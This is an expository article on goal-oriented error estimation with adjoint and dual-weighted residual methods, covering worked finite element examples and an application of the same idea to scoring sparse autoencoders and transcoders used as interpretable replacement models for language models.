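# Goal-oriented error estimation: measuring the error in one chosen output of a numerical model or an interpretable replacement model

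## Why the error in one output differs from the average error

Goal-oriented error estimation is a branch of numerical analysis, the study of how computers approximate solutions to mathematical problems. It estimates how far one chosen output of an approximate computation is from the value an exact computation would give. Engineers use it mostly for simulations of fluids and solids, which may produce millions of numbers when the user needs only one, such as the drag on a wing.

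A similar mismatch occurs in research on neural networks. Researchers often explain a large language model by studying a simpler replacement model, which they commonly score by how closely it matches the original on average, although a safety question may depend on a single output. The components needed to estimate the error in that one output also exist for language models, but nobody appears to have published the complete estimator.

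### A simulation and the number it is for

To compute the drag on a wing, a program starts from the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how a viscous fluid moves. There is no known formula for their solution around a wing, so the program has to approximate it. It divides the space around the wing into a mesh of small cells and replaces the equations with a large but finite system of algebraic equations for the density, momentum and energy of the air in each cell. This step is called discretisation. A finer mesh usually brings the result closer to the true solution but requires more computation. After solving the system, the program adds up the pressure and friction forces over the wing's surface to get the drag.

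Drag is the quantity of interest in this case, meaning the one number, computed from the full solution, that the user needs to get right. It is usually written $J$. In soft-tissue simulations, the quantity of interest may instead be a deflection, a stress or a mean value over a region (Becker, Chouly and colleagues, 2025, *Dual Weighted Residual-driven adaptive mesh refinement to enhance biomechanical simulations*).

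Small errors in drag matter in aircraft design. Fidkowski and Darmofal (2011), in *Review of Output-Based Error Estimation and Mesh Adaptation in Computational Fluid Dynamics*, describe a workshop at which groups from industry, government and universities computed the drag of the same wing and fuselage. Their drag coefficients (drag scaled by air density, speed and wing area) varied by 0.0025, which on a large transport aircraft is equivalent to more than 100 passengers. The groups used different codes and turbulence models, so the meshes cannot account for all of the variation, but they probably account for some of it. In a further test on a wing alone, one code with one turbulence model seemed to converge to different drag values on two independently built families of meshes.

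The error here is the difference between the exact solution of the chosen equations and the solution the computer found. It does not include any error in how the equations describe real air.

### Error, residual and norm

A linear system is enough to state the definitions. Write the discretised equations as

$$A u = b,$$

where $u$ is the list of unknowns, the matrix $A$ encodes the equations and $b$ holds the known inputs, such as sources and boundary values. Let the output be a weighted sum of the unknowns, $J(u) = g \cdot u$. The vector $g$ is the readout. If the user wants only the last unknown, $g$ is zero everywhere except for a 1 in the last place; if the user wants the average of $N$ unknowns, every entry of $g$ is $1/N$.

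Suppose a cheaper computation returns $\tilde u$ instead of $u$. The *error* is the exact answer minus the approximate one, $e = u - \tilde u$, and the error in the output is $J(u) - J(\tilde u) = g \cdot e$. In practice nobody knows $e$, because nobody has $u$. The *residual* is the amount by which the approximation fails to satisfy the original equations:

$$r = b - A\tilde u.$$

Anyone who has $\tilde u$ can compute the residual $r$. It is related to the error $e$ by $r = Ae$, so a zero residual means a zero error whenever the system has a unique solution. However, a small residual does not guarantee a small error, as the example below shows.

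A *norm* measures the size of a vector with one non-negative number. The most familiar is the Euclidean norm, which for an error vector $e$ is $\|e\| = \sqrt{e_1^2 + e_2^2 + \dots}$. Dividing its square by the number of entries gives the mean squared error. For a quantity that varies over space, an integral replaces the sum. Structural engineers often prefer the energy norm, which measures an error by the elastic energy it would store. All of these measures are global, meaning that they combine errors from everywhere, regardless of what the user will do with the solution.

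Suppose the true vector is $(10, 1)$ and two approximations to it are $(9, 1)$ and $(10, 0)$. Each is off by 1 in a single entry, so both have a squared error of 1. Let the readout be $g = (0.1, 2)$. The true output is then $0.1 \times 10 + 2 \times 1 = 3$. The approximation $(9, 1)$ gives 2.9, an error of 0.1. The approximation $(10, 0)$ gives 1, an error of 2, which is twenty times as large.

If only the norm of the error is known, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $|g \cdot e| \le \|g\| \, \|e\|$, still bounds the error in the output. The bound is about 2.002 for both approximations, which is almost exactly the actual output error for $(10, 0)$ but about twenty times the actual error for $(9, 1)$. The norm doesn't include the error's direction, so the inequality has to allow for the worst one.

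The approximation $(9, 1.05)$ has a slightly larger squared error than either of the others, but its output is exactly 3 because its two errors cancel. An accurate output is therefore no evidence that the rest of the solution is accurate, and the errors would show up in a different readout.

### Weights for defects

The readout $g$ converts errors into output errors, but the errors it acts on are unknown. A useful method instead needs a weight for each equation's residual.

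Kast (2017), in *An Introduction to Adjoints and Output Error Estimation in Computational Fluid Dynamics*, gets to them with a simple observation. Finding all of $u = A^{-1} b$ takes the whole inverse matrix. Finding only its last entry takes only the last row of that inverse. The entries of that row also measure sensitivity: if the first is zero, changing $b_1$ leaves the output alone, and if it is large, a small change in $b_1$ moves the output a lot. For a general readout, the corresponding row is a weighted combination of the rows of the inverse,

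$$z^{\mathsf T} = g^{\mathsf T} A^{-1}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad A^{\mathsf T} z = g.$$

The vector $z$ is the *adjoint solution*, also called the dual solution, and its entries are the adjoint weights. The second form takes less computation because it requires one extra linear solve for the chosen output instead of an inverse.

In the two-entry example, let $A$ multiply the first unknown by 1 and the second by 0.1, so that $b = (10, 0.1)$. The approximation $(9, 1)$ then has residual $(1, 0)$, and $(10, 0)$ has residual $(0, 0.1)$. The second approximation has a residual ten times smaller but an output error twenty times larger. The adjoint weights are $z = (0.1, 20)$. Multiplying each residual entry by its weight gives $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$ for the first approximation and $20 \times 0.1 = 2$ for the second. These are the true output errors, which follows from an exact identity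 for linear problems.

In a flow simulation, the two sets of weights can look very different. Drag depends directly only on the air at the wing's surface, so $g$ is zero almost everywhere else, but the adjoint weights are not. Kast plots them for the drag on an aerofoil (a wing's cross-section) tilted 5 degrees to the stream. A band of strong sensitivity stretches forward from the leading edge into the oncoming air, because disturbances there travel downstream and hit the wing. Fidkowski and Darmofal give a more troublesome case, in which the flow separates from the surface and a small disturbance upstream can shift the point of separation and so change the drag. Refining the mesh where errors near the wing are large might miss other regions that affect the drag.

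Refining the mesh only where it affects the chosen output can make the computation smaller. In Kast's example of a three-dimensional wing flying close to the speed of sound, this gave an accurate value for drag with fewer than a million unknowns. Refining the mesh everywhere would have taken more than ten million. The larger figure is an extrapolation, because more than one round of uniform refinement would have required too much computation.

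According to Endtmayer, Langer and colleagues (2024), in *A Posteriori Single- and Multi-Goal Error Control and Adaptivity*, the error estimates of the 1970s used global norms, and pioneering work by Babuška and Rheinboldt inspired adaptive versions of the finite element method, which builds a solution out of simple functions on each cell. Estimates based on duality, the pairing of a problem with its adjoint, took shape in the 1990s, and a survey by Eriksson, Estep, Hansbo and Johnson gathered much of that work. In 2001, Becker and Rannacher brought this work together in *An optimal control approach to a posteriori error estimation*. They argued that in most applications a global norm gives no useful bound on the quantities of physical interest. Older estimates also relied on a stability constant, a single worst-case factor between the size of the residual and the size of the error, whose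 value was usually unknown. Becker and Rannacher replaced it with local weights from an approximate adjoint solution and called the result the dual-weighted residual method, or DWR. Bruchhäuser, Margenberg and Bause (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Space-Time Adaptivity for the Navier-Stokes Equations*, apply DWR to flows that change over time. *A shock-fitting approach to high-order simulation of viscous hypersonic flows* (2026) applies it to a cylinder at more than 17 times the speed of sound, with the heat reaching the wall as the quantity of interest.

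### Stand-ins for neural networks

A coarse mesh is an example of a *surrogate*, a simpler model used in place of a more detailed one. Interpretability research, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, also uses surrogates.

A neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer combines its inputs using parameters fixed during training and applies a simple nonlinear function. The numbers the layers produce are the network's *activations*. Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of activations for each one, called the *residual stream*, which is unrelated to the residual $b - A\tilde u$. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back. Attention sublayers move information between tokens, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayers process each token's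 vector separately, using a wide row of units called neurons. At the end, the model turns the last vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. Apart from a rescaling step, each logit is the dot product of that vector with a fixed vector. It therefore has the form $g \cdot u$, and the example of $(9, 1)$ and $(10, 0)$ could also describe two imperfect copies of a network's activations.

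Networks also have something close to adjoint weights. *Backpropagation* applies the chain rule from the output back towards the input, and one backward pass gives the gradient of a chosen output, or its rate of change with respect to every activation. Training uses the gradient of a loss, but the same method works for any single number the network computes. Kast describes the same order of work in simulations of time-dependent flow, where the program runs forward in time, stores the states, and then solves the adjoint equations backwards from the end. Because a network is nonlinear, its gradient is exact only for very small changes.

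The original network is hard to read directly because many of its neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label individually. One possible explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that polysemantic neurons can also arise without any overlap, if the feature directions are rotated away from the neuron axes.

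A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that rebuilds a layer's activations from a few active features. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) describes a version in which an encoder maps the activation vector to a much longer list of feature values, a selection step keeps the $k$ largest and sets the others to zero, and a decoder maps the resulting list back to the original space. Researchers can try to name a feature by looking at which texts activate it. They can also feed the rebuilt vector into the remaining layers and see what the model predicts.

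A *transcoder* is a sparse network trained to imitate the input-output behaviour of an MLP layer. When a transcoder and an SAE both target an MLP's output, as in *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of image-generating models, the transcoder predicts that output from the MLP's input, while the SAE receives the output itself and reconstructs it. A transcoder can therefore replace the layer, which an SAE cannot do.

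A *replacement model* is a neural network in which sparse, more interpretable parts replace some of the dense ones. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at the AI company Anthropic by replacing a language model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For a given prompt, with the attention patterns and normalisation factors held fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, so a researcher can trace influence by following the largest contributions back from the output to the words that produced them.

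But the explanation then describes the replacement model rather than the original. The best replacement that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which were limited to cases where the original was right but less than 80% confident. They warn that even where the outputs agree, the replacement may be using different mechanisms. It is also unclear how much the learned features are needed. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that when a neuron is at its most active, it is about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature, and that in the later layers of many models, over half of all feature activations come from features that closely copy a single neuron. A model that uses neurons instead of learned features is still a replacement, though, because it drops all but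 the strongest activations.

The usual score for how well an SAE or transcoder does its job is the *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU), the average squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of what is being reconstructed. For activation vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with mean $\bar x$ and reconstructions $\hat x_i$,

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum_i \|x_i - \hat x_i\|^2}{\sum_i \|x_i - \bar x\|^2}.$$

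*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) explains that a value of 0 means perfect reconstruction, a value of 1 is no better than always predicting the mean, and values above 1 are possible when the reconstruction is even worse.

FVU is a global norm, so it can be small even when the error in one output is large. Suppose the first entry of an activation vector has a variance of 100 across many inputs, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. A surrogate reproduces the first entry perfectly and always replaces the second with its mean. Its FVU is $1/101$, so it explains 99% of the variance in the vector. With the readout $(0.1, 2)$ from before, the output has a variance of $0.01 \times 100 + 4 \times 1 = 5$, and the surrogate fails to explain 4 of that, or 80% of the variance in the output the user wanted.

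The variances in that example are invented, but trained dictionaries can be just as lopsided. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports SAEs that explain 99.96% of the activation variance in one language model. When a single dominant direction is excluded, the same SAEs leave 33% of the variance unexplained.

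## Deriving the estimator from the adjoint problem

The weighted residuals in the two-entry example matched the true output errors because of an identity that holds for every linear system. The identity carries over to the finite element method, where an extra property of the residual limits which weights are usable. For nonlinear problems, it holds only up to a remainder term, which is usually small.

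### The linear identity

Let $u$ solve $Au = b$, let $\tilde u$ be any approximation to it, and let $z$ solve $A^{\mathsf T} z = g$. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
J(u) - J(\tilde u) &= g \cdot (u - \tilde u) && \text{because } J \text{ is a weighted sum} \\
&= (A^{\mathsf T} z) \cdot (u - \tilde u) && \text{by the definition of } z \\
&= z \cdot A(u - \tilde u) && \text{by the definition of the transpose} \\
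&= z \cdot (b - A\tilde u) && \text{because } Au = b \\
&= z \cdot r.
\end{aligned}
$$

These steps don't depend on where $\tilde u$ came from. It could be from a coarse mesh, a solver that stopped early or a guess, and it doesn't have to be close to $u$.

The identity requires the exact $z$, and solving for $z$ takes about as much work as solving for $u$. Anyone who has the exact $z$ also doesn't need an error estimate, because setting $\tilde u = 0$ in the identity gives the exact output, $J(u) = z \cdot b$. Giles and Pierce (2001), in *Adjoint Error Correction for Integral Outputs*, point out that computing the output this way saves work only when the same output is needed for many different inputs $b$, since one adjoint solution then serves all of them.

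Error estimation instead relies on an approximate adjoint $\tilde z$, which splits the identity in two:

$$J(u) - J(\tilde u) = \tilde z \cdot r + (z - \tilde z) \cdot r.$$

A program can compute $\tilde z \cdot r$ but not the other term. Because $r = A(u - \tilde u)$, the other term multiplies the error in the adjoint by the error in the solution, so it is small when both errors are small. Rough weights are therefore still useful. If the adjoint solver in the two-entry example had returned 18 instead of 20 for the second weight, the estimate for $(10, 0)$ would have been 1.8 instead of the true 2.

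### The same identity for finite elements

In a differential equation the unknown is a function instead of a list of numbers. Take $-u'' = f$ on the interval from 0 to 1, with $u = 0$ at both ends. This one-dimensional Poisson equation describes, for example, the sag of a stretched string under a load $f$. Multiplying it by a *test function* $v$ that is also zero at both ends, and integrating by parts, gives

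$$\int_0^1 u' v' \, dx = \int_0^1 f v \, dx \qquad \text{for every test function } v.$$

This is the *weak form* of the equation. It contains only first derivatives, so it still makes sense for a function made of straight pieces, which has no second derivative at its corners. The usual shorthand is $a(u, v) = \ell(v)$, where $a$ corresponds to the matrix $A$ and $\ell$ to $b$.

A finite element program restricts the search to a finite-dimensional set $V_h$, such as the continuous functions that are straight on each cell of a mesh with cell size $h$. It looks for the $u_h$ in $V_h$ that satisfies $a(u_h, v_h) = \ell(v_h)$ for every $v_h$ in $V_h$. The residual becomes a rule that assigns a number to each test function,

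$$r(v) = \ell(v) - a(u_h, v),$$

and the adjoint problem is to find the $z$ for which $a(v, z) = J(v)$ for every $v$. Massing, Rognes and Logg, in *A posteriori error estimates and adaptivity*, fit the derivation on one line:

$$J(u) - J(u_h) = J(u - u_h) = a(u - u_h, z) = \ell(z) - a(u_h, z) = r(z).$$

These are the same steps as for matrices. But the finite element residual has a property that a general residual lacks: $r(v_h) = 0$ for every $v_h$ in $V_h$, because that is the very equation the program solved. The name for this is *Galerkin orthogonality*, since it is equivalent to $a(u - u_h, v_h) = 0$, which makes the error perpendicular to every function in $V_h$ as measured by $a$. It allows anyone to subtract any discrete function from the weight without changing the total:

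$$J(u) - J(u_h) = r(z) = r(z - v_h) \qquad \text{for every } v_h \text{ in } V_h.$$

For a finite element solution, only the part of $z$ that the mesh cannot represent contributes to the output error, so the size of $z$ is a poor guide to where the mesh needs refining. Where $z$ is large but almost linear across each cell, a piecewise-linear mesh is already good enough for this output.

### A worked example with two elements

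Let $f = 1$ and let the output be the integral $J(u) = \int_0^1 u \, dx$. The exact solution is $u = x(1 - x)/2$, so $J(u) = 1/12$.

We split the interval into two equal elements. A continuous function that is straight on each half and zero at both ends is a tent with its peak at $x = 1/2$, so the only unknown is its height $c$. Testing with a tent of height 1, whose slopes are $2$ and $-2$, gives $4c = 1/2$, so $c = 1/8$. The area under the solution is $1/16$, and the error in the output is $1/12 - 1/16 = 1/48$, a quarter of the exact value.

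The adjoint problem is to find $z$ such that $\int v' z' \, dx = \int v \, dx$ for every $v$. This is the same as the original problem because $a$ is symmetric and the readout here equals the load, so $z = x(1 - x)/2$ as well. To split $r(z)$ into local pieces, we integrate by parts on each element. As in Massing and colleagues' treatment of the Poisson equation, this produces a residual $f + u_h''$ inside each element and another at each corner where the slope of $u_h$ jumps. Inside both elements $u_h'' = 0$, so the residual is 1. At the midpoint the slope falls from $1/4$ to $-1/4$, which contributes $-\tfrac12$ times the weight at that point.

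Let $i_h z$ be the *interpolant* of $z$, the function in $V_h$ that agrees with $z$ at the mesh points. On the left element, $z - i_h z = \tfrac{x}{2}\left(\tfrac12 - x\right)$, and its integral from 0 to $1/2$ is $1/96$. By symmetry, the integral over the right element is also $1/96$.

| Weight | Left element | Corner at 1/2 | Right element | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z$ | 1/24 | −1/16 | 1/24 | 1/48 |
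| $z - i_h z$ | 1/96 | 0 | 1/96 | 1/48 |
| $z_h$, the adjoint from the same mesh | 1/32 | −1/16 | 1/32 | 0 |

The weights $z$ and $z - i_h z$ both give the true error of $1/48$. With $z$, the numbers for individual elements are several times larger and mostly cancel, so they would be misleading for choosing which elements to refine. With $z - i_h z$, each element's number is its actual share of the error.

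The adjoint computed on the same mesh, $z_h$, gives an error estimate of exactly zero, although the output is off by 25%. Since $z_h$ belongs to $V_h$, Galerkin orthogonality forces $r(z_h) = 0$ on every mesh and for every output. Becker and colleagues warn of the same problem in their biomechanical simulations, and it is why practical programs compute or reconstruct the adjoint in a richer set of functions than they use for the solution.

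A zero estimate can also be correct. Suppose the output is the height at the midpoint, $J(u) = u(1/2)$. Its adjoint solution $z$ is a tent with its peak at $1/2$, which $V_h$ contains, so $r(z) = 0$ for the exact $z$. The computed height, $1/8$, is exact, although the same two-element solution is 25% off for another output.

Choosing $v_h = z_h$ gives another way to write the error,

$$J(u) - J(u_h) = a(u - u_h, \; z - z_h),$$

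in which each factor is an error that shrinks as the mesh gets finer. For a problem like this one, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns it into a bound, the energy norm of $u - u_h$ times that of $z - z_h$. *A posteriori error estimation for coarse or distorted meshes* (2026) makes the bound computable by replacing each norm with a guaranteed upper estimate. In the two-element example the bound equals the true error, because $u = z$. That is a best case. Suppose instead that the load acts only on the left half and the output is the integral over the right half. Then $u_h$ is exact on the right and the output error is zero, but each energy norm is $\sqrt{1/96}$, so the bound is $1/96$. The product ignores where the two errors are, and as *Signed QoI Gaps for Goal-Oriented Error Estimation* (2026) notes, this can make it very pessimistic.

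### Nonlinear problems

A nonlinear problem has no single correct weight, because the sensitivity of the output to a defect changes with the solution. For example, suppose the equation is $u^2 = 4$ with $u$ positive, the output is $u$ itself, and the approximation is 1.9. The residual is $4 - 1.9^2 = 0.39$ and the true error is 0.1.

The weight is the rate at which the root of $u^2 = b$ changes with $b$, which is $1/(2u)$. At the exact solution the weight is 0.25, so the estimate is $0.25 \times 0.39 = 0.0975$, which is too small by 0.0025. At the approximation the weight is about 0.2632, so the estimate is about 0.1026, which is too large by about 0.0026. The average of the two estimates is 0.10007, about forty times closer to the true error of 0.1 than either one. Changing the approximation to 1.95 halves the true error. The error in each one-sided estimate then falls to about a quarter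 of its previous value, and the error in the average falls to about an eighth.

Becker and Rannacher proved the general version of this. Write the nonlinear equations as $a(u)(v) = 0$ for every test function $v$, and use primes for derivatives, so that $J'(u)(v)$ is the rate at which $J$ changes when $u$ moves in the direction $v$. The adjoint problem is to find $z$ with

$$a'(u)(v, z) = J'(u)(v) \qquad \text{for every } v.$$

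The adjoint problem is linear in $z$ even though the original problem is nonlinear in $u$. Rannacher emphasises in *Adaptive Finite Element Methods for Partial Differential Equations* that it therefore takes only one linear solve, whereas the original problem usually takes several.

The discrete solutions $u_h$ and $z_h$ satisfy the same equations with every function restricted to $V_h$. Each leaves a residual:

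$$\rho(v) = -a(u_h)(v), \qquad \rho^*(v) = J'(u_h)(v) - a'(u_h)(v, z_h).$$

The *primal residual* $\rho$ is the defect in the original equations, and the *adjoint residual* $\rho^*$ is the defect in the adjoint equations. The Becker–Rannacher theorem is

$$J(u) - J(u_h) = \tfrac12 \, \rho(z - \psi_h) + \tfrac12 \, \rho^*(u - \varphi_h) + R_h$$

for any $\psi_h$ and $\varphi_h$ in $V_h$, where the remainder $R_h$ is cubic in the errors $u - u_h$ and $z - z_h$. Halving both errors divides it by about eight.

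The proof borrows the *Lagrangian* from constrained optimisation, where it combines a quantity with the constraints on it, each multiplied by an unknown number or function. Here the quantity is $J$, the constraints are the equations, and the adjoint solution is the multiplier:

$$\mathcal L(u, z) = J(u) - a(u)(z).$$

At the exact pair $(u, z)$ the equations hold, so the last term vanishes and $\mathcal L = J(u)$. The term also vanishes at the discrete pair, because $z_h$ is in $V_h$, so $\mathcal L = J(u_h)$. The output error is therefore the difference between these two values of $\mathcal L$. $\mathcal L$ is also stationary at the exact pair. A small change in $z$ has no effect because $u$ satisfies the original equations, and a small change in $u$ has no first-order effect because $z$ satisfies the adjoint equations.

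The difference in $\mathcal L$ between the discrete pair and the exact pair is the integral of its slope along the straight line joining them. The trapezoidal rule approximates that integral by the average of the slopes at the two ends. The slope is zero at the exact end and $\rho(z - z_h) + \rho^*(u - u_h)$ at the discrete end. Half of that sum is the theorem's main part, and Galerkin orthogonality allows any $\psi_h$ and $\varphi_h$ in place of $z_h$ and $u_h$.

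The trapezoidal rule is exact when the slope changes at a constant rate, so its error depends only on the third derivative of $\mathcal L$. With $x_h$ for the discrete pair and $e$ for the difference between the pairs,

$$R_h = \tfrac12 \int_0^1 \mathcal L'''(x_h + s e)(e, e, e) \; s(s - 1) \, ds.$$

A Taylor expansion shows what happens to the second-order term. Let $e_u = u - u_h$ and collect the curvature of the output and of the equations in $Q = J''(u_h)(e_u, e_u) - a''(u_h)(e_u, e_u, z_h)$. Then, up to third-order terms,

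$$J(u) - J(u_h) \approx \rho(z - \psi_h) - \tfrac12 Q \qquad \text{and} \qquad J(u) - J(u_h) \approx \rho^*(u - \varphi_h) + \tfrac12 Q.$$

The primal residual alone is off by half of $Q$ in one direction and the adjoint residual by the same amount in the other, so averaging them cancels $Q$. In a linear problem with a linear output, $Q$ and $R_h$ are zero and the two residual terms are equal. The error then also equals $\ell(z) - \ell(z_h)$, as *On efficient numerical solution of linear algebraic systems* (2020) sets out. In the two-element example, this is again $1/12 - 1/16$.

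The averaged version is harder to use because evaluating $\rho^*(u - \varphi_h)$ requires a better approximation of $u$ as well as of $z$. Becker and colleagues use only the primal residual for their soft-tissue models and accept the larger remainder, which they hope is negligible.

The theorem also assumes that the program has solved its discrete equations exactly, but iterative solvers stop before that. For an arbitrary pair $\tilde u$ and $\tilde z$, the last term of the Lagrangian no longer vanishes, and the formula gains a term $\rho(\tilde z)$, the leftover residual weighted by the approximate adjoint. Endtmayer and colleagues use this term to decide when to stop the solver. (Their printed formula has a minus sign in front of it, but the Lagrangian gives a plus.) The equation $u^2 = 4$ is an example. Its adjoint residual is zero, and the formula reduces to the average of the two one-sided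 estimates.

Almost everyone drops the cubic term $R_h$. Endtmayer and colleagues report earlier work in which it was of higher order for the Navier–Stokes equations, but caution that dropping it might not be safe in general. The term is small only when the errors are small, which they may not be on a very coarse mesh. Rannacher likewise notes that the formula is meaningful only if the discrete solution converges to the exact one as the mesh gets finer. *Linearization Errors in Discrete Goal-Oriented Error Estimation* (2023) instead keeps the linearisation errors and derives an estimate that exactly equals the difference in output between a coarse and a fine set of functions.

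### Adding the estimate back to the output

Since the estimate has a sign, one can add it to the computed output instead of reporting it as an error:

$$J_{\text{corrected}} = J(\tilde u) + \tilde z \cdot r.$$

*Adjoint methods for PDEs* (Giles and Süli, 2010), a survey that first appeared in 2002, covers both this correction and error estimation by duality. Giles writes in *Error analysis* that the correction grew out of work begun in 1996 on quantities such as lift and drag.

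For a nonlinear problem the same formula applies, with the adjoint computed at $\tilde u$. In the example $u^2 = 4$, it changes 1.9 to about 2.0026. One step of Newton's method gives the same value, because the residual weighted by the discrete adjoint equals the first-order change in the output that the next Newton step would produce, as Endtmayer and colleagues prove.

The correction is zero for a Galerkin solution paired with an adjoint from the same mesh, as the table showed, because the residual is orthogonal to that adjoint. The method is therefore most directly useful for finite difference and finite volume codes, whose residuals don't have this orthogonality. A transcoder's error on a single prompt doesn't have it either, because training fits the transcoder to an average over many prompts.

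How much error remains after the correction? Giles, Pierce and Süli (2004), in *Progress in adjoint error correction for integral functionals*, answer this for a linear differential equation $Lu = f$. Turn the approximate solutions into functions $u_h$ and $z_h$, for instance by drawing a smooth curve through the computed values. Then

$$J(u) = J(u_h) + \int z_h \, (f - L u_h) \, dx + \int (z - z_h)(f - L u_h) \, dx,$$

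where the middle term is the correction and the last is the error that remains. That last term contains the adjoint error directly, but it contains the residual $f - Lu_h = L(u - u_h)$ instead of the solution error. To get a bound proportional to $\|u - u_h\| \, \|z - z_h\|$, the residual has to be of the same order of size as $u - u_h$. Both functions also have to satisfy the boundary conditions, or else the correction needs a matching boundary term.

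When these conditions hold, the correction doubles the order of accuracy. If the errors in $u_h$ and $z_h$ both shrink like $h^p$, the error in the corrected output shrinks like $h^{2p}$. With $p = 2$, halving the cell size divides the error by 16 instead of 4.

Piecewise-linear finite elements don't meet the condition on the residual, because differentiating a function with corners makes its error much worse. According to Giles and colleagues, if $L$ contains derivatives up to order $m$, the residual typically shrinks only like $h^{p-m}$ and the output error like $h^{2p-m}$. For the Poisson equation with linear elements, $p = m = 2$, so the output is only second-order accurate. The two-element example fits this, since its output error on a uniform mesh is $h^2/12$. Replacing the piecewise-linear solution with a smoother curve through the same values can restore fourth-order accuracy, and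 the correction is then nonzero.

Giles and Pierce tested the correction on a one-dimensional Poisson problem, which they solved by finite differences before drawing cubic splines through the results. With 16 cells, the corrected output was more than 200 times as accurate as the uncorrected one. Their *Analysis of Adjoint Error Correction for Superconvergent Functional Estimates* (2001) reports an improvement of more than 60,000 times for an idealised flow around an aerofoil on a mesh of 128 by 32 cells. Both problems have known exact solutions that are mostly smooth, which favours the method, although the aerofoil had a sharp trailing edge.

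The smoothness condition is sufficient but not always necessary. Giles and colleagues tested Burgers' equation, a simple nonlinear model of fluid motion, using approximations whose residual was only first-order accurate. Their analysis suggested third-order accuracy for the corrected output, but they measured fourth-order accuracy. They suspect that the leading parts of the residual and the adjoint error cancel, as they had proved for a related flow problem. Without the boundary term, the output in the same test would have been only second-order accurate.

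A user can either correct the output with the estimate or report the estimate as the output's error, but not both. After the correction, the estimate no longer describes the remaining error, so the corrected value needs a new estimate. For linear problems, Giles and colleagues bound the remaining error by $\|L^{-1}\| \, \|Lu_h - f\| \, \|L^* z_h - g\|$, where $L^*$ is the adjoint of $L$ and $g$ is the readout. The two residual norms are computable, but $\|L^{-1}\|$ is a worst-case constant of the kind that dual weighting was meant to avoid, and outside the simplest problems it may itself need a numerical estimate.

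## Running the estimator, refining the model and checking the result

The formulas for the output error apply to one solution on one mesh. In practice, a program estimates the error, refines the mesh where most of the error originates and solves again, often many times. The quality of the final estimate depends largely on how the program approximates the adjoint solution and which terms it leaves out.

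### The adaptive loop

Becker and colleagues use this loop for soft tissue:

1. Solve the discrete equations on the current mesh to get $u_h$.
2. Compute an approximate adjoint solution $\hat z$ in a richer set of functions than $V_h$.
3. Compute the estimate $\eta = r(\hat z)$, and stop if $|\eta|$ is below the tolerance.
4. Split the estimate into one contribution per cell, using the weight $\hat z - i_h \hat z$.
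5. Sort the cells by the size of their contributions and mark them from the top until the marked cells account for a chosen fraction of the total.
6. Refine the marked cells, plus any neighbours that have to change for the mesh to fit together, and go back to step 1.

The rule in step 5 is called Dörfler marking. If four cells contribute 5, 3, 1 and 1 and the fraction is 0.8, the program refines the first two. A smaller fraction adds fewer cells per round but takes more rounds.

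The solver in step 1 doesn't need to converge fully, because further iterations bring little benefit once its error is small next to the mesh error. *Two-side a posteriori error estimates for the DWR method* (Endtmayer, Langer and Wick, 2018) stops Newton's method once the solver's contribution to the output error is below 1% of the error estimate from the previous mesh.

Steps 3 and 5 treat signs differently. Suppose two cells contribute $+3$ and $-2$. The estimated output error is their sum, 1, which is the number to compare with the tolerance. For marking, the program uses the sizes 3 and 2, because both cells are inaccurate and their errors may not cancel on the next mesh. The sum of the sizes, 5, is a poor estimate of the output error. *Linearization Errors in Discrete Goal-Oriented Error Estimation* states that such sums can be far too large for continuous finite elements and can lead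 to inefficient meshes. Its remedy, which Endtmayer and colleagues also use, is to multiply the weight by each of a set of overlapping functions that add up to 1 everywhere. This assigns the error to mesh vertices and avoids integrating by parts on each cell.

In the two-element Poisson problem, both elements contributed equally to the error in $\int_0^1 u \, dx$. If the output is instead the integral over the left half only, the whole output error, $1/96$, comes from the left element. The residual is still 1 inside both elements, and the adjoint solution is nonzero on both. But the adjoint solution is a straight line on the right element, which the mesh represents exactly, so that element contributes no error. Splitting the left element in half reduces the output error to $1/384$ and adds one unknown. Splitting the right element as well adds a second unknown without reducing the output error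 further.

### Approximating the adjoint solution

Solving the adjoint problem with the same mesh and the same functions as $u_h$ gives an error estimate of zero, so step 2 has to change one of them. The program can keep the mesh and use higher-order functions, such as quadratics where $u_h$ uses straight pieces, or it can keep the straight pieces and halve the width of every cell. Either way, the adjoint problem has about four times as many unknowns as the original on a triangular mesh, and about eight times as many on a tetrahedral one. According to *Linearization Errors*, this linear solve may still take no more work than the nonlinear solve for $u_h$ on the original mesh.

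Local reconstruction takes much less computation. The program solves the adjoint problem on the original mesh and then fits a smoother function through the result, usually on small groups of neighbouring cells. Becker and colleagues say this can be a little less accurate.

The usual score for an estimate is the *effectivity index*, the estimated error divided by the true error. A value of 1 means the estimate is exact, and a value below 1 means it is too small. The options compare as follows for the two-element problem with output $\int_0^1 u \, dx$ and true error $1/48$.

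| Adjoint solution | Unknowns in the adjoint solve | Estimate | Effectivity index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight pieces, same mesh | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Straight pieces, mesh twice as fine | 3 | 1/64 | 0.75 |
| Quadratic pieces, same mesh | 3 | 1/48 | 1 |
| Parabola through the same-mesh values | 1 | 1/48 | 1 |

The finer mesh gives 0.75 because the estimate leaves out the error that this mesh would still have. In a linear problem, the estimate equals the change in the output if the program solved the original problem in the richer set of functions. With four elements the output error would be $1/192$, so the estimate is $1/48 - 1/192 = 1/64$.

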